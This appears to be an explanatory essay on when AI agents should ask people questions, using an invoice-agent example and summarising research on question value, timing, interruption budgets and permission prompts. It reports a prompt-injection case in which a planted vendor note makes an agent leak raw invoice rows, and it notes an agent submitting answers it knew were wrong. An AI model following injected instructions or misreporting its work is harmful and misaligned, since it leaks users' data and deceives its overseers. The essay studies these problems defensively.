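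The other test used a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty came close to the rule's accuracy, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the model's reasoning effort was set above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. In a test with a smaller model where users could correct answers, the agent using the rule needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more.

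The invoice agent could use the same idea by booking one invoice, showing the clerk the result and waiting for a correction before doing the rest. A wrong quarter might then take six minutes to fix instead of 60. At a 20% chance of error, that is 1.2 minutes on average, so acting first takes less time than a five-minute question, as long as the clerk was going to look at that first invoice anyway. This doesn't work for the payment, because the correction would come too late.

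Language models played the users in this study. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is decent, but a simulated user doesn't step away or lose patience. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest testing with real people as a next step. Their agent also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because of the follow-up it makes possible.

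### Where the estimates go wrong

The rule requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong, and language models don't always estimate this accurately. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for medical diagnosis, where more is at stake. If the invoice agent puts the chance of a wrong quarter at 5% when it is really 20%, it will skip a question that would have saved the clerk an average of seven minutes, after subtracting the time to answer.

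Rough estimates are good enough when the two sides of the comparison are far apart. In the bank details example, the agent could underestimate the chance of fraud tenfold and still reach the right decision. Precision matters more near the break-even point, but a slightly wrong estimate does little harm there. The damage comes from badly wrong estimates in cases that looked safe.

The harm done by a mistake or an interruption is harder to estimate than the example suggests. If the rework takes 30 minutes, the agent should ask once the chance of a mistake passes about 17%, and if it takes two hours, the figure is about 4%. Nobody may know how long the rework will take until the mistake happens. Dong and colleagues gave every question the same penalty, which they call a first approximation, but a clerk's fifth interruption in an hour is surely worse than the first. An answer also becomes less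 useful as the work proceeds, so a question worth asking at invoice 3 can be pointless by invoice 390.

A company can set some of these numbers in advance. The finance manager could tell the agent to assume that an interruption takes ten minutes and that no payment can be recovered. These assumptions would be crude, but the agent would at least be using the company's estimate of its employees' time.

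No choice of numbers helps when the agent hasn't thought of a possibility. If it never occurs to the agent that "Q3" could mean anything but July to September, it gives that reading a probability of 100% and calculates that asking about the quarter has no value. The designer can instruct the agent to write down a second plausible reading, and what it would do differently under that reading, before it settles on one. This might reveal the ambiguity in "Q3", but it won't reveal a gap that becomes visible only after an hour of work, in a file the agent reads too quickly.

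### Gaps that agents do not notice

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, an AI data company, built *HIL-BENCH* (Human-in-the-Loop Benchmark) to test whether agents notice such gaps. They took 300 tasks from existing tests, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and had trained annotators hide three to five *blockers* in each. A blocker is a gap that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. About 42% were missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count quick pit stops. Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

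Most blockers become apparent only during the work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of them. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it could not.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague a question at any time. If the question targets a blocker, the colleague supplies the missing information. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". *Recall* is the share of blockers the agent asked about, and *precision* is the share of its questions that were relevant. The score, *Ask-F1*, is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

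The four models in the main experiment solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks when they were given all the missing information. They did far worse when they had to work out for themselves what was missing. The table combines both kinds of task and counts a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Blockers asked about | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
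|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 49% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 29% | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 25% | 53% | 34% |

The ability seems to be improving quickly in the models OpenAI has released since. GPT-5.5 found twice as many blockers as GPT-5.4 with no loss of precision. Models can also be trained directly in this ability. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each relevant question, penalized it for each irrelevant one, and added a final reward for the share of blockers it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks.

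Agents don't always ask when they notice a problem. The researchers classified 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database tasks as cases where the agent had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of these, the agent had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and could have asked, but it submitted the answer anyway.

The benchmark probably understates how well agents would do in an office. Every task contains gaps, and the annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a standard default, so a sensible guess never works. The simulated colleague also refuses to answer questions that are too broad, while a real one might ask what the agent meant. Even so, one model can solve nearly nine in ten of these database tasks when it has the facts but fewer than four in ten when it has to ask for them, and more skill at writing queries won't fix that shortfall.

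### Questions that nobody needed to answer

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. Their agent sees a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. It must either act on one item or ask one question. Each request appears twice with the same wording, once with a list that contains a single matching item and once with a list that makes the request ambiguous. Four of the five models in the main study asked a question on 82% to 93% of the unambiguous requests. The fifth, Phi-4, asked on about 36%.

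Those rates don't describe AI agents in general. The models were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted. They screened 11 model families for the later part of the study. Three asked about every unambiguous request, and two almost never asked, even about ambiguous ones. One of those two acted on all 100 ambiguous requests and picked the wrong item 62 times.

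The researchers also examined the models' internal activity as they chose whether to ask. In the four models that asked most often, this activity correctly indicated that the request was clear, but the models asked anyway. When the researchers altered this signal in two models, the decision hardly ever changed. Phi-4, by contrast, asked needless questions mostly when it was closer to being unsure. Better detection of ambiguity might therefore help Phi-4, but it would do little for the others, which already detected it.

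Telling one model not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of corrections it needed from a simulated supervisor in all three runs, in one run from 67 to 80 per 200 requests. Changing the model's internal activity directly, and only when it was about to ask about a clear request, cut its total failures by 74% to 83%, but made it slightly more likely to act on ambiguous requests without asking. Most companies can't make that kind of change to a commercial model.

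In an early version of the experiment, three models asked a question, received the answer and then asked again in 45% to 67% of cases because the software did not show them their own earlier question. When the researchers included it, the repeats disappeared in both models they retested. A designer whose agent keeps asking should check what information the agent receives before changing its behavior.

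Studies have found both that agents miss half the gaps in their instructions and that they ask when there is no gap, partly because the studies tested different models on very different work. With three items on a screen, an agent can fail only by misjudging a choice it can already see, but in a large codebase it has to find the choice first. The same model can also fail in both ways. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, nearly two-thirds of them irrelevant, and still missed about 40% of the blockers.

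The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it asks at the right times. A company that tracks only this number might reduce it and believe the agent has improved, when the agent is guessing at more account codes. The company needs to count the questions whose answers the agent already had and the mistakes in finished work that a question would have prevented.

### What developers tell their models

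AI companies publish guidelines for their models' behavior, including when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires a *scope of autonomy*, an understanding between the user and the agent about which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause. The product may set the scope, or the agent may propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent replies with a short list that includes a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour limit and the assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights.

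A good scope should settle the uncertainties that matter most and avoid needless exchanges later. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything. The agent has to keep to the agreed scope, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, it must tell the user and seek approval. Every scope needs a time limit after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one.

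When a request is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to assume that the user has ordinary, reasonable preferences and to avoid trivial questions. The model may make a safe guess and state its assumptions. It should lean towards asking before any consequential action if the instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, may contain a slip such as a missing "not", or may have come from someone else. When it is unsure of the user's goals, it should minimize "expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". This is close to the value-of-information rule, but without numerical estimates.

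OpenAI also wants agents to look for a safer action before they ask. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the agent can offer to archive them, which the user can reverse. Under the rule, fewer questions are then worth asking because a mistake does less harm.

These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that mostly concerns other matters, such as teenagers and false premises, but also includes a few small, unspecified edits. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the general aim is for agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, which OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow.

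Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, gives more attention to how much time an agent can waste on long tasks by stopping for human input. It asks Claude to look for ways around this, such as asking someone a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also asks for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

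The two companies agree about irreversible actions but differ more on everything else. OpenAI relies on limits that the user and the agent set beforehand, while Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment during the work. An invoice agent following OpenAI's approach would probably raise "Q3" in its proposed scope, before opening any invoices. Under Anthropic's approach, it might send the clerk the question, match invoices to orders while it waits, and book nothing until the clerk answers.

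## Choosing the moment and sharing a person's attention

A worthwhile question can still come at the wrong time. If the invoice agent asks what "Q3" means after it has booked 300 invoices, the answer is too late for most of them. If it asks while the clerk is adding up a column of figures, the clerk has to start the column again. The agent's work and the clerk's work proceed separately, so a good time to ask for one may not be a good time for the other.

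### How far the agent has committed itself

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They used 84 task variants, each missing information the agent needed, from three sets of tests: MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). The researchers inserted the missing information as a user message, and the agents couldn't ask for it themselves. The message came at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work, based on how many actions the same model needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had full instructions from the start or never received the missing information. With up to four models and three attempts at each variant in each condition, there were more than 6,000 runs.

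The missing information could be a *goal* (what to produce), an *input* (where to find the data), a *constraint* (a rule or threshold) or background knowledge. There were too few cases of missing background knowledge to conclude much about it. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Tests and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
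|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
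| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, telling agents the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as telling them at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet and the agents assumed the wrong file format. When corrected halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished the wrong file. Information about inputs kept some value until about the midpoint, partly because agents can often find the right data by looking around, but the gain by then was small, at three points over never being told.

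The other tests don't show such a steep decline. In code repair, learning the goal at 90% still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. In the simulated office, the timing of goal information made no detectable difference, probably because the agents failed most of those tasks even with full instructions. The 10% window was therefore found only in short tasks with one right approach, and it is based on 18 combinations of task and model. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may recover better from a late answer.

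Later answers wasted more work in all three sets of tests. In code repair, the agents took 0.7 unnecessary actions before an answer that came 10% of the way through the task, and 10.4 before one that came at 90%. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, since some of the actions counted as unnecessary may have given the agent useful information.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a limit on the value of information (VOI) at time *t*:

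VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(0) is what the answer would have been worth at the start. *C*(*t*) is the agent's *commitment*, which runs from 0 to 1. The paper defines it as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information, but under that definition a single booking at the start could put it at 1. The formula makes more sense if *C*(*t*) is the share of the job's dependent work that the agent has already done. The true value may be lower than the limit, because fitting a late answer into half-finished work also takes effort.

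In the earlier "Q3" example, an answer saved 12 minutes on average and took the clerk five minutes to give. Once the agent has booked 100 of the 400 invoices, *C* is 0.25 and the answer can save at most nine minutes. After about 233 invoices, the answer saves no more than the five minutes the clerk spends giving it, and the agent may as well finish and state its assumption.

For the changed bank details, however, commitment stays at 0 until the company sends its payments at 5 p.m., and then jumps to 1. An answer at 3 p.m. is therefore as good as one at 10 a.m., as long as someone still has time to call the supplier before then. A designer can also keep commitment low by changing the order of the work. If the agent matches all 400 invoices to purchase orders before it books any, the question about the quarter is as useful at the end of the matching as at the start.

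Agents don't seem to time their questions this way on their own. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which three models could ask a simulated user for help, and warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Both asked late for finding out what the user wants. The designer of the invoice agent could require it to settle the meaning of "Q3" before the first booking, instead of leaving the timing to the model.

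### What the person is doing

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey looked for the moments when an interruption does the least harm. They showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most people agreed on, and that the worst would be points in the middle of a less clearly defined step.

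Sixteen students then edited documents, summarized short films and searched for publications online. During some of these tasks, a full-screen message showed a paragraph of news, and they had to choose a headline for it. In the editing task, the best moment was just after a correction and the worst was during one. Compared with the best moments, students rated their annoyance 56% higher at the worst moments and 43% higher at random ones. Frustration followed a similar pattern. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly the students returned to them. The group was small, and in the film task the badly timed message covered the film, which few office interruptions would do.

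*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that interrupted people can work faster but feel more stressed. In the study, 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager with an inbox to clear. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, they took about 20.5 minutes to answer the emails when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when not. They made no more errors when interrupted, though their emails were slightly shorter when the supervisor's questions were on the same topic as the emails. They rated their stress at 6.9 on a 20-point scale without interruptions and at 9.1 or 9.5 with them, depending on the topic of the interruptions. They also reported more frustration and effort when interrupted.

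A company that measured only how quickly the clerk works would miss this harm. A question about invoices may cause it even when the clerk is already working on invoices. In the experiment, questions about human resources raised stress as much as questions about hot dogs for the company party. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would get used to the interruptions or wear out.

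Two studies of AI coding assistants support offering help at boundaries in a developer's work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), 15 professional developers worked for five days with an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a boundary, such as just after they had recorded a finished change, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) likewise found that the best time to step in was between subtasks. However, a message after every completed block of code was too much, and the assistant was often wrong when it took a new comment or a text selection as a sign that the user wanted help. These percentages probably don't apply to an agent's questions, because developers can ignore a suggestion without consequence, whereas an agent may be unable to continue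 without an answer.

An agent usually has little information about what the clerk is doing. The simplest solution is to put its questions in a list that the clerk opens between tasks, and to interrupt only for those that can't wait. Adamczyk and Bailey proposed software that holds a message until a suitable moment within its time limit. If the agent detects the new bank details at 10 a.m. and whoever is authorized to check them needs to start by 4:30 p.m., the software has six and a half hours to find a pause in that person's work. If it finds none, it should interrupt anyway.

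### Grouping questions and working while they wait

If nine invoices lack account codes, one message listing all nine disturbs the clerk less than nine separate messages. But grouping delays the earliest question until the last one is ready, so it makes sense to group questions by deadline. The invoice agent could ask about "Q3" and the spending limit before it books anything, ask for all the missing codes together once it has matched all the invoices, and ask about the bank details separately, because that question has its own deadline and goes to a different person.

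While the agent waits for answers, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on them. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait before providing anything that depends on the answer from agents that ask but provide it anyway. The invoice agent should wait before it books anything, but it can keep matching invoices.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this affects the decision to ask. At each time step, an agent can either search existing records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question, which waits until the person is free. The model assigns a penalty to delays, searches, questions and answers.

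An agent with other work to do may need to ask a person sooner than an idle agent would. In one example, the person is free half the time and a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with one step of work left should ask immediately, because the person can answer while it works, whereas a search would delay that work. The chance that the person ends up answering is 50% with the idle agent and 75% with the agent that has work left.

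This early question makes sense partly because the agent can withdraw it. While the person is busy, the agent searches for the answer itself and cancels the question if it finds it. In the example, this lowers the total cost only slightly, to 3.55 from 3.60 for an agent that must stop searching once it has asked. The work finishes sooner, but the person answers more often.

Working on something else can confuse the agent, too. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), all seven coding agents completed fewer tasks, at higher cost, when the researchers switched them between unfinished tasks in one session. Matching invoices while a question about them is open is a much milder switch, but giving the agent an unrelated job in the same session while it waits would probably be unwise.

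### One person and several agents

So far the clerk has had one agent, but many software developers already run several at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 regular users, who found it a burden to coordinate the agents, monitor them and recover the context of each one after an interruption.

Robotics researchers ran into this problem two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, which is how long it can work without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. The usual formula is:

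fan-out = (time an agent runs unattended ÷ time each request takes) + 1

If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the clerk's time, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6. While the clerk attends to one agent, the other five are working.

This assumes that the clerk notices each request at once and remembers what the agent was doing. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the time each request takes in the bottom of the fraction. Vehicles wait when the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. In a simulation where each operator supervised four unmanned aircraft, including this time lowered the predicted number by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that needed attention only for exceptions, the number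 fell by 36%.

If the clerk needs four extra minutes to regain the context of each agent's work, the fan-out drops to 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5. Supervising that many agents would still take all of the clerk's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the clerk could supervise about four agents, or only two if regaining context takes the four extra minutes.

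Grouping questions also helps here. If each agent has enough independent work to run for an hour and then asks three questions together, the clerk spends 12 minutes answering them but regains the context only once, which takes 4 minutes. Each visit therefore takes 16 minutes, and the fan-out rises from 3.5 to 60 ÷ 16 + 1 = 4.75.

Researchers disagree about whether the basic formula overestimates or underestimates how many robots a person can handle. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common versions give estimates that are too high. What people achieve also depends on how well they judge the time a robot can run alone. A clerk who checks a properly working agent every five minutes gains little from its ability to run alone for 20. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest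 manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, and its size depended on how much the times varied and which robot the person served first. The lower estimates seem safer for planning an office workflow, since simulated operators don't have other work to do.

Unlike an aircraft, an invoice agent can stop and wait for an answer. If a clerk supervises too many agents, the result is usually that some sit idle, unless the designer has allowed them to guess when nobody answers.

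When several questions are waiting, no priority score based only on a question's own task always gives the best order for answering them, as Wang and colleagues proved. In their counterexample, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is even less urgent but which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C.

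Their method penalizes each question for the delay it imposes on the others. Finding the exact best schedule becomes impractical with many tasks, so the method solves every pair of tasks exactly and adds up the delays that the two cause each other by sharing one person. Suppose two tasks can do nothing but wait for the person, who is free half the time. Answering one first delays the other by two steps on average. If the penalty for each step of delay is 4 for one task and 1 for the other, the less urgent task waits, and sharing the person adds a penalty of 2.

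On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost was 18% to 31% lower on average than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. In another test, agents built on a language model chose suppliers, and the method was compared with a version that ignored the competition for the person's time. When searches were expensive and the person was rarely free, the method's cost was 11% lower, though the savings varied widely between the ten sets of tasks. When searches were expensive but the person was always free, its cost was no lower. The model assumes that the person appears at random and answers one question at a time, always correctly. A real clerk is more likely to open the list after lunch and answer everything on it, which is another reason to have the questions ready together.

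### Limits on the number of questions

A cruder way to protect the clerk's attention is to cap the number of questions an agent may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such *interruption budgets* with eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks. Once an agent had used up its budget, it had to continue without asking. Confirmations that company policy required didn't count towards the cap.

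The researchers scored the burden on the user by both the number and the quality of the questions. Each question adds 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it isn't worth asking, for example because the user has already answered it. A language model did the scoring. As a check, two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75% of the time. Needless questions seem to have been the main reason. Question length predicted their judgments hardly better than chance.

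| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Reward lost, in points out of 100 | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but they would have earned much of that without asking anything, so the last column is the fairer measure. By that measure, agents limited to one question lose half the benefit of asking.

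Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule didn't reduce it at all, so the rule's good results in its original tests may not carry over to every setting. When added to a budget, reviewing each question before it went out, using a record of everything the user had already said, cut the burden by another 13% with little loss of reward. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

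The right cap on questions depends on the model. On telecom support tasks, GPT-6-Astra gained 32 points by asking 1.6 questions per session, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained less than six points. The right cap may also depend on the users, who in this study were simulated and revealed details only when asked. When the researchers let them volunteer more, as in the original tests, the caps still reduced the burden, but asking questions helped less.

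A cap of three questions suits a customer service chat better than a run of 400 invoices. For the invoice agent, the company could allow three interruptions a day, each with a group of questions, and exempt anything that requires someone's authority. It should also change the rule so that once the agent reaches the limit, it sets doubtful invoices aside for the next day instead of guessing, which could cause mistakes.

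### Answers that can be reused

Questions are least tiring when the clerk has to answer them only once. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for lasting preferences before they need them. Its 20 invented users had 284 hidden preferences between them, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. An agent first did everyday tasks for a user, who would state a preference if asked about it but never volunteered one. Later, while the user was offline, the agent had to make decisions that depended on those preferences, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

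Eight models made the right decision in 15% to 24% of cases, and in 83% to 97% when Wu and colleagues told them the relevant preference. The low scores are partly due to the study's design, because the researchers kept only cases where a sensible agent that didn't know the preference would choose wrongly. But the models also rarely asked about preferences. When instructed to ask about a lasting preference in every session, seven of the eight complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions were about one that mattered later. Neither this instruction nor a gentler reminder closed more than about 16% of the gap between the two scores for any model.

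The agents in that test had to guess what might matter in a future task. An invoice agent has an easier job, because its ordinary questions already show which decisions the clerk has to repeat. When it asks for the account code on a freight charge, it can add, "Use this code for all freight from this supplier?" If the question takes five minutes and comes up every month, a standing answer saves the clerk nearly an hour a year.

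A standing answer applies to future cases, so it should be as narrow as the case that prompted it. "Use this code for freight from this supplier" is safe enough, but "accept this supplier's new bank details in future" would remove the check that catches fraud. Wu and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for learning preferences could ask intrusive questions or keep the answers longer than people expect, and they recommend letting users change and delete what an agent has stored. The clerk also needs this control because account codes change, and an agent that no longer asks will keep using the old one.

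## Writing a request that a person can answer

The person answering a decision request may have spent the last hour on other work or may never have seen the task. The request therefore has to include the information they need to decide, but many permission prompts omit some of it.

### Commands without their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, for example by deleting them, overwriting them or leaking secret keys. In 31 of the reports, part of the cause was a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a long line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the file. The only change was from "hello" to "replaced", which the prompt could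 have shown in a few words.

Short commands can leave out even more. Approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks routine. Reading the prompt more carefully doesn't help, because it doesn't show that code.

We can't tell from the 31 reports how often bad prompts cause harm, since people rarely report a prompt that caused no trouble. Better wording also wouldn't have helped in the 80 reports where actions were approved automatically. But it is hard to blame a reviewer for approving a command when the prompt didn't show what it would do.

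Zhong and colleagues let the agent run the command first. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps every change separate from the user's real files until the user has seen a list of what the agent added, altered or deleted. It still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before and needed fewer responses from the user. The invoice agent can do something similar with draft payments.

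Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 widely used agent products, 15 of which ask for approval during a run. They describe these approvals along six dimensions:

- **Object:** what the person approves, such as a command, a group of actions, a plan, a set of file changes or a wider permission.
- **Granularity:** whether one approval covers a command, a tool, a plan or a whole session.
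- **Trigger:** what makes the agent stop, such as a risky action, a rule the user wrote or the agent's own low confidence.
- **Response options:** what the person can answer.
- **Fatigue mitigation:** how the product reduces the number of prompts, for example by remembering an answer.
- **Information shown:** anything from a bare "Allow this action?" to the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a before-and-after comparison or a summary with details on demand.

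The products give the least information in the prompts they show most often. They usually show a before-and-after comparison for file changes and a readable summary for plans, but most prompts concern a single command and show only its text. A programmer may be able to judge a command from its text, but an accounts clerk probably can't. The review relied on public documents from April 2026 and earlier, so some of these prompts may have improved since.

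### The same facts, organized differently

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a better permission prompt helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note, an attack called *prompt injection*, lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

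The 80 reviewers were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and judged 12 proposed actions. Six were legitimate and six violated the user's instructions, which made 960 decisions in all. The interfaces were:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- a prompt that added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient
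- a prompt that also included the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps in time order
- a prompt with the same facts as the log version, organized around the consequence of the action

The consequence version quoted the user's instructions at the top and listed the exact action. Just above the buttons, it stated the combined effect, which was that the "attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approving would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the supporting log entries, which the reviewer could open. It did not state whether the action broke the rule.

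| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, rather than from reorganizing them. Reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe requests with the short description and about a third with the instructions and log. When the same facts were reorganized, unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29 out of 120. After adjustment for the type of task, its length and the order of the decisions, the reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.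 The reorganized version is probably better, but the study was too small to be sure.

The evidence that the consequence version saved time is a little stronger. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score was 0.210 with the short description, 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the consequence version.

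With the fuller consequence version, reviewers refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 with the short description. They also took twice as long and rated their workload at 43 instead of 27. These drawbacks are acceptable for a $20,000 payment to an unfamiliar account, but no clerk should have to review 400 requests this way.

The reorganized prompt gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of steps, such as data passing through several intermediate files. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

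In the experiment, the stated consequence was always correct, but a real product would need software to work it out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others, and it detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when its records were complete, but only 64% when some were missing. A reviewer may well believe a confidently worded summary that is wrong, and the experiment didn't test this. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a clerk would meet, and people pay less attention when nearly every request is fine.

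### Two requests about one bank account

Suppose the invoice agent finds the new bank details on invoice 212 and sends the clerk this message:

> I've verified invoice 212 from Harlow Packaging against its purchase order. The vendor's payment information has been updated. OK to proceed?
>
> [Yes] [Yes, and don't ask again] [No]

A better request would go to the person who is authorized to change supplier records:

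> **Has Harlow Packaging really changed its bank account?**
>
> Invoice 212, for $20,000, lists a bank account ending in 9032. Our records have an account ending in 4471, which we used for Harlow's last 11 invoices.
>
> If you change the record, $20,000 will go to the new account at 5 p.m. today, and later payments to Harlow will go there too. If the account belongs to a fraudster, we probably won't get the money back.
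>
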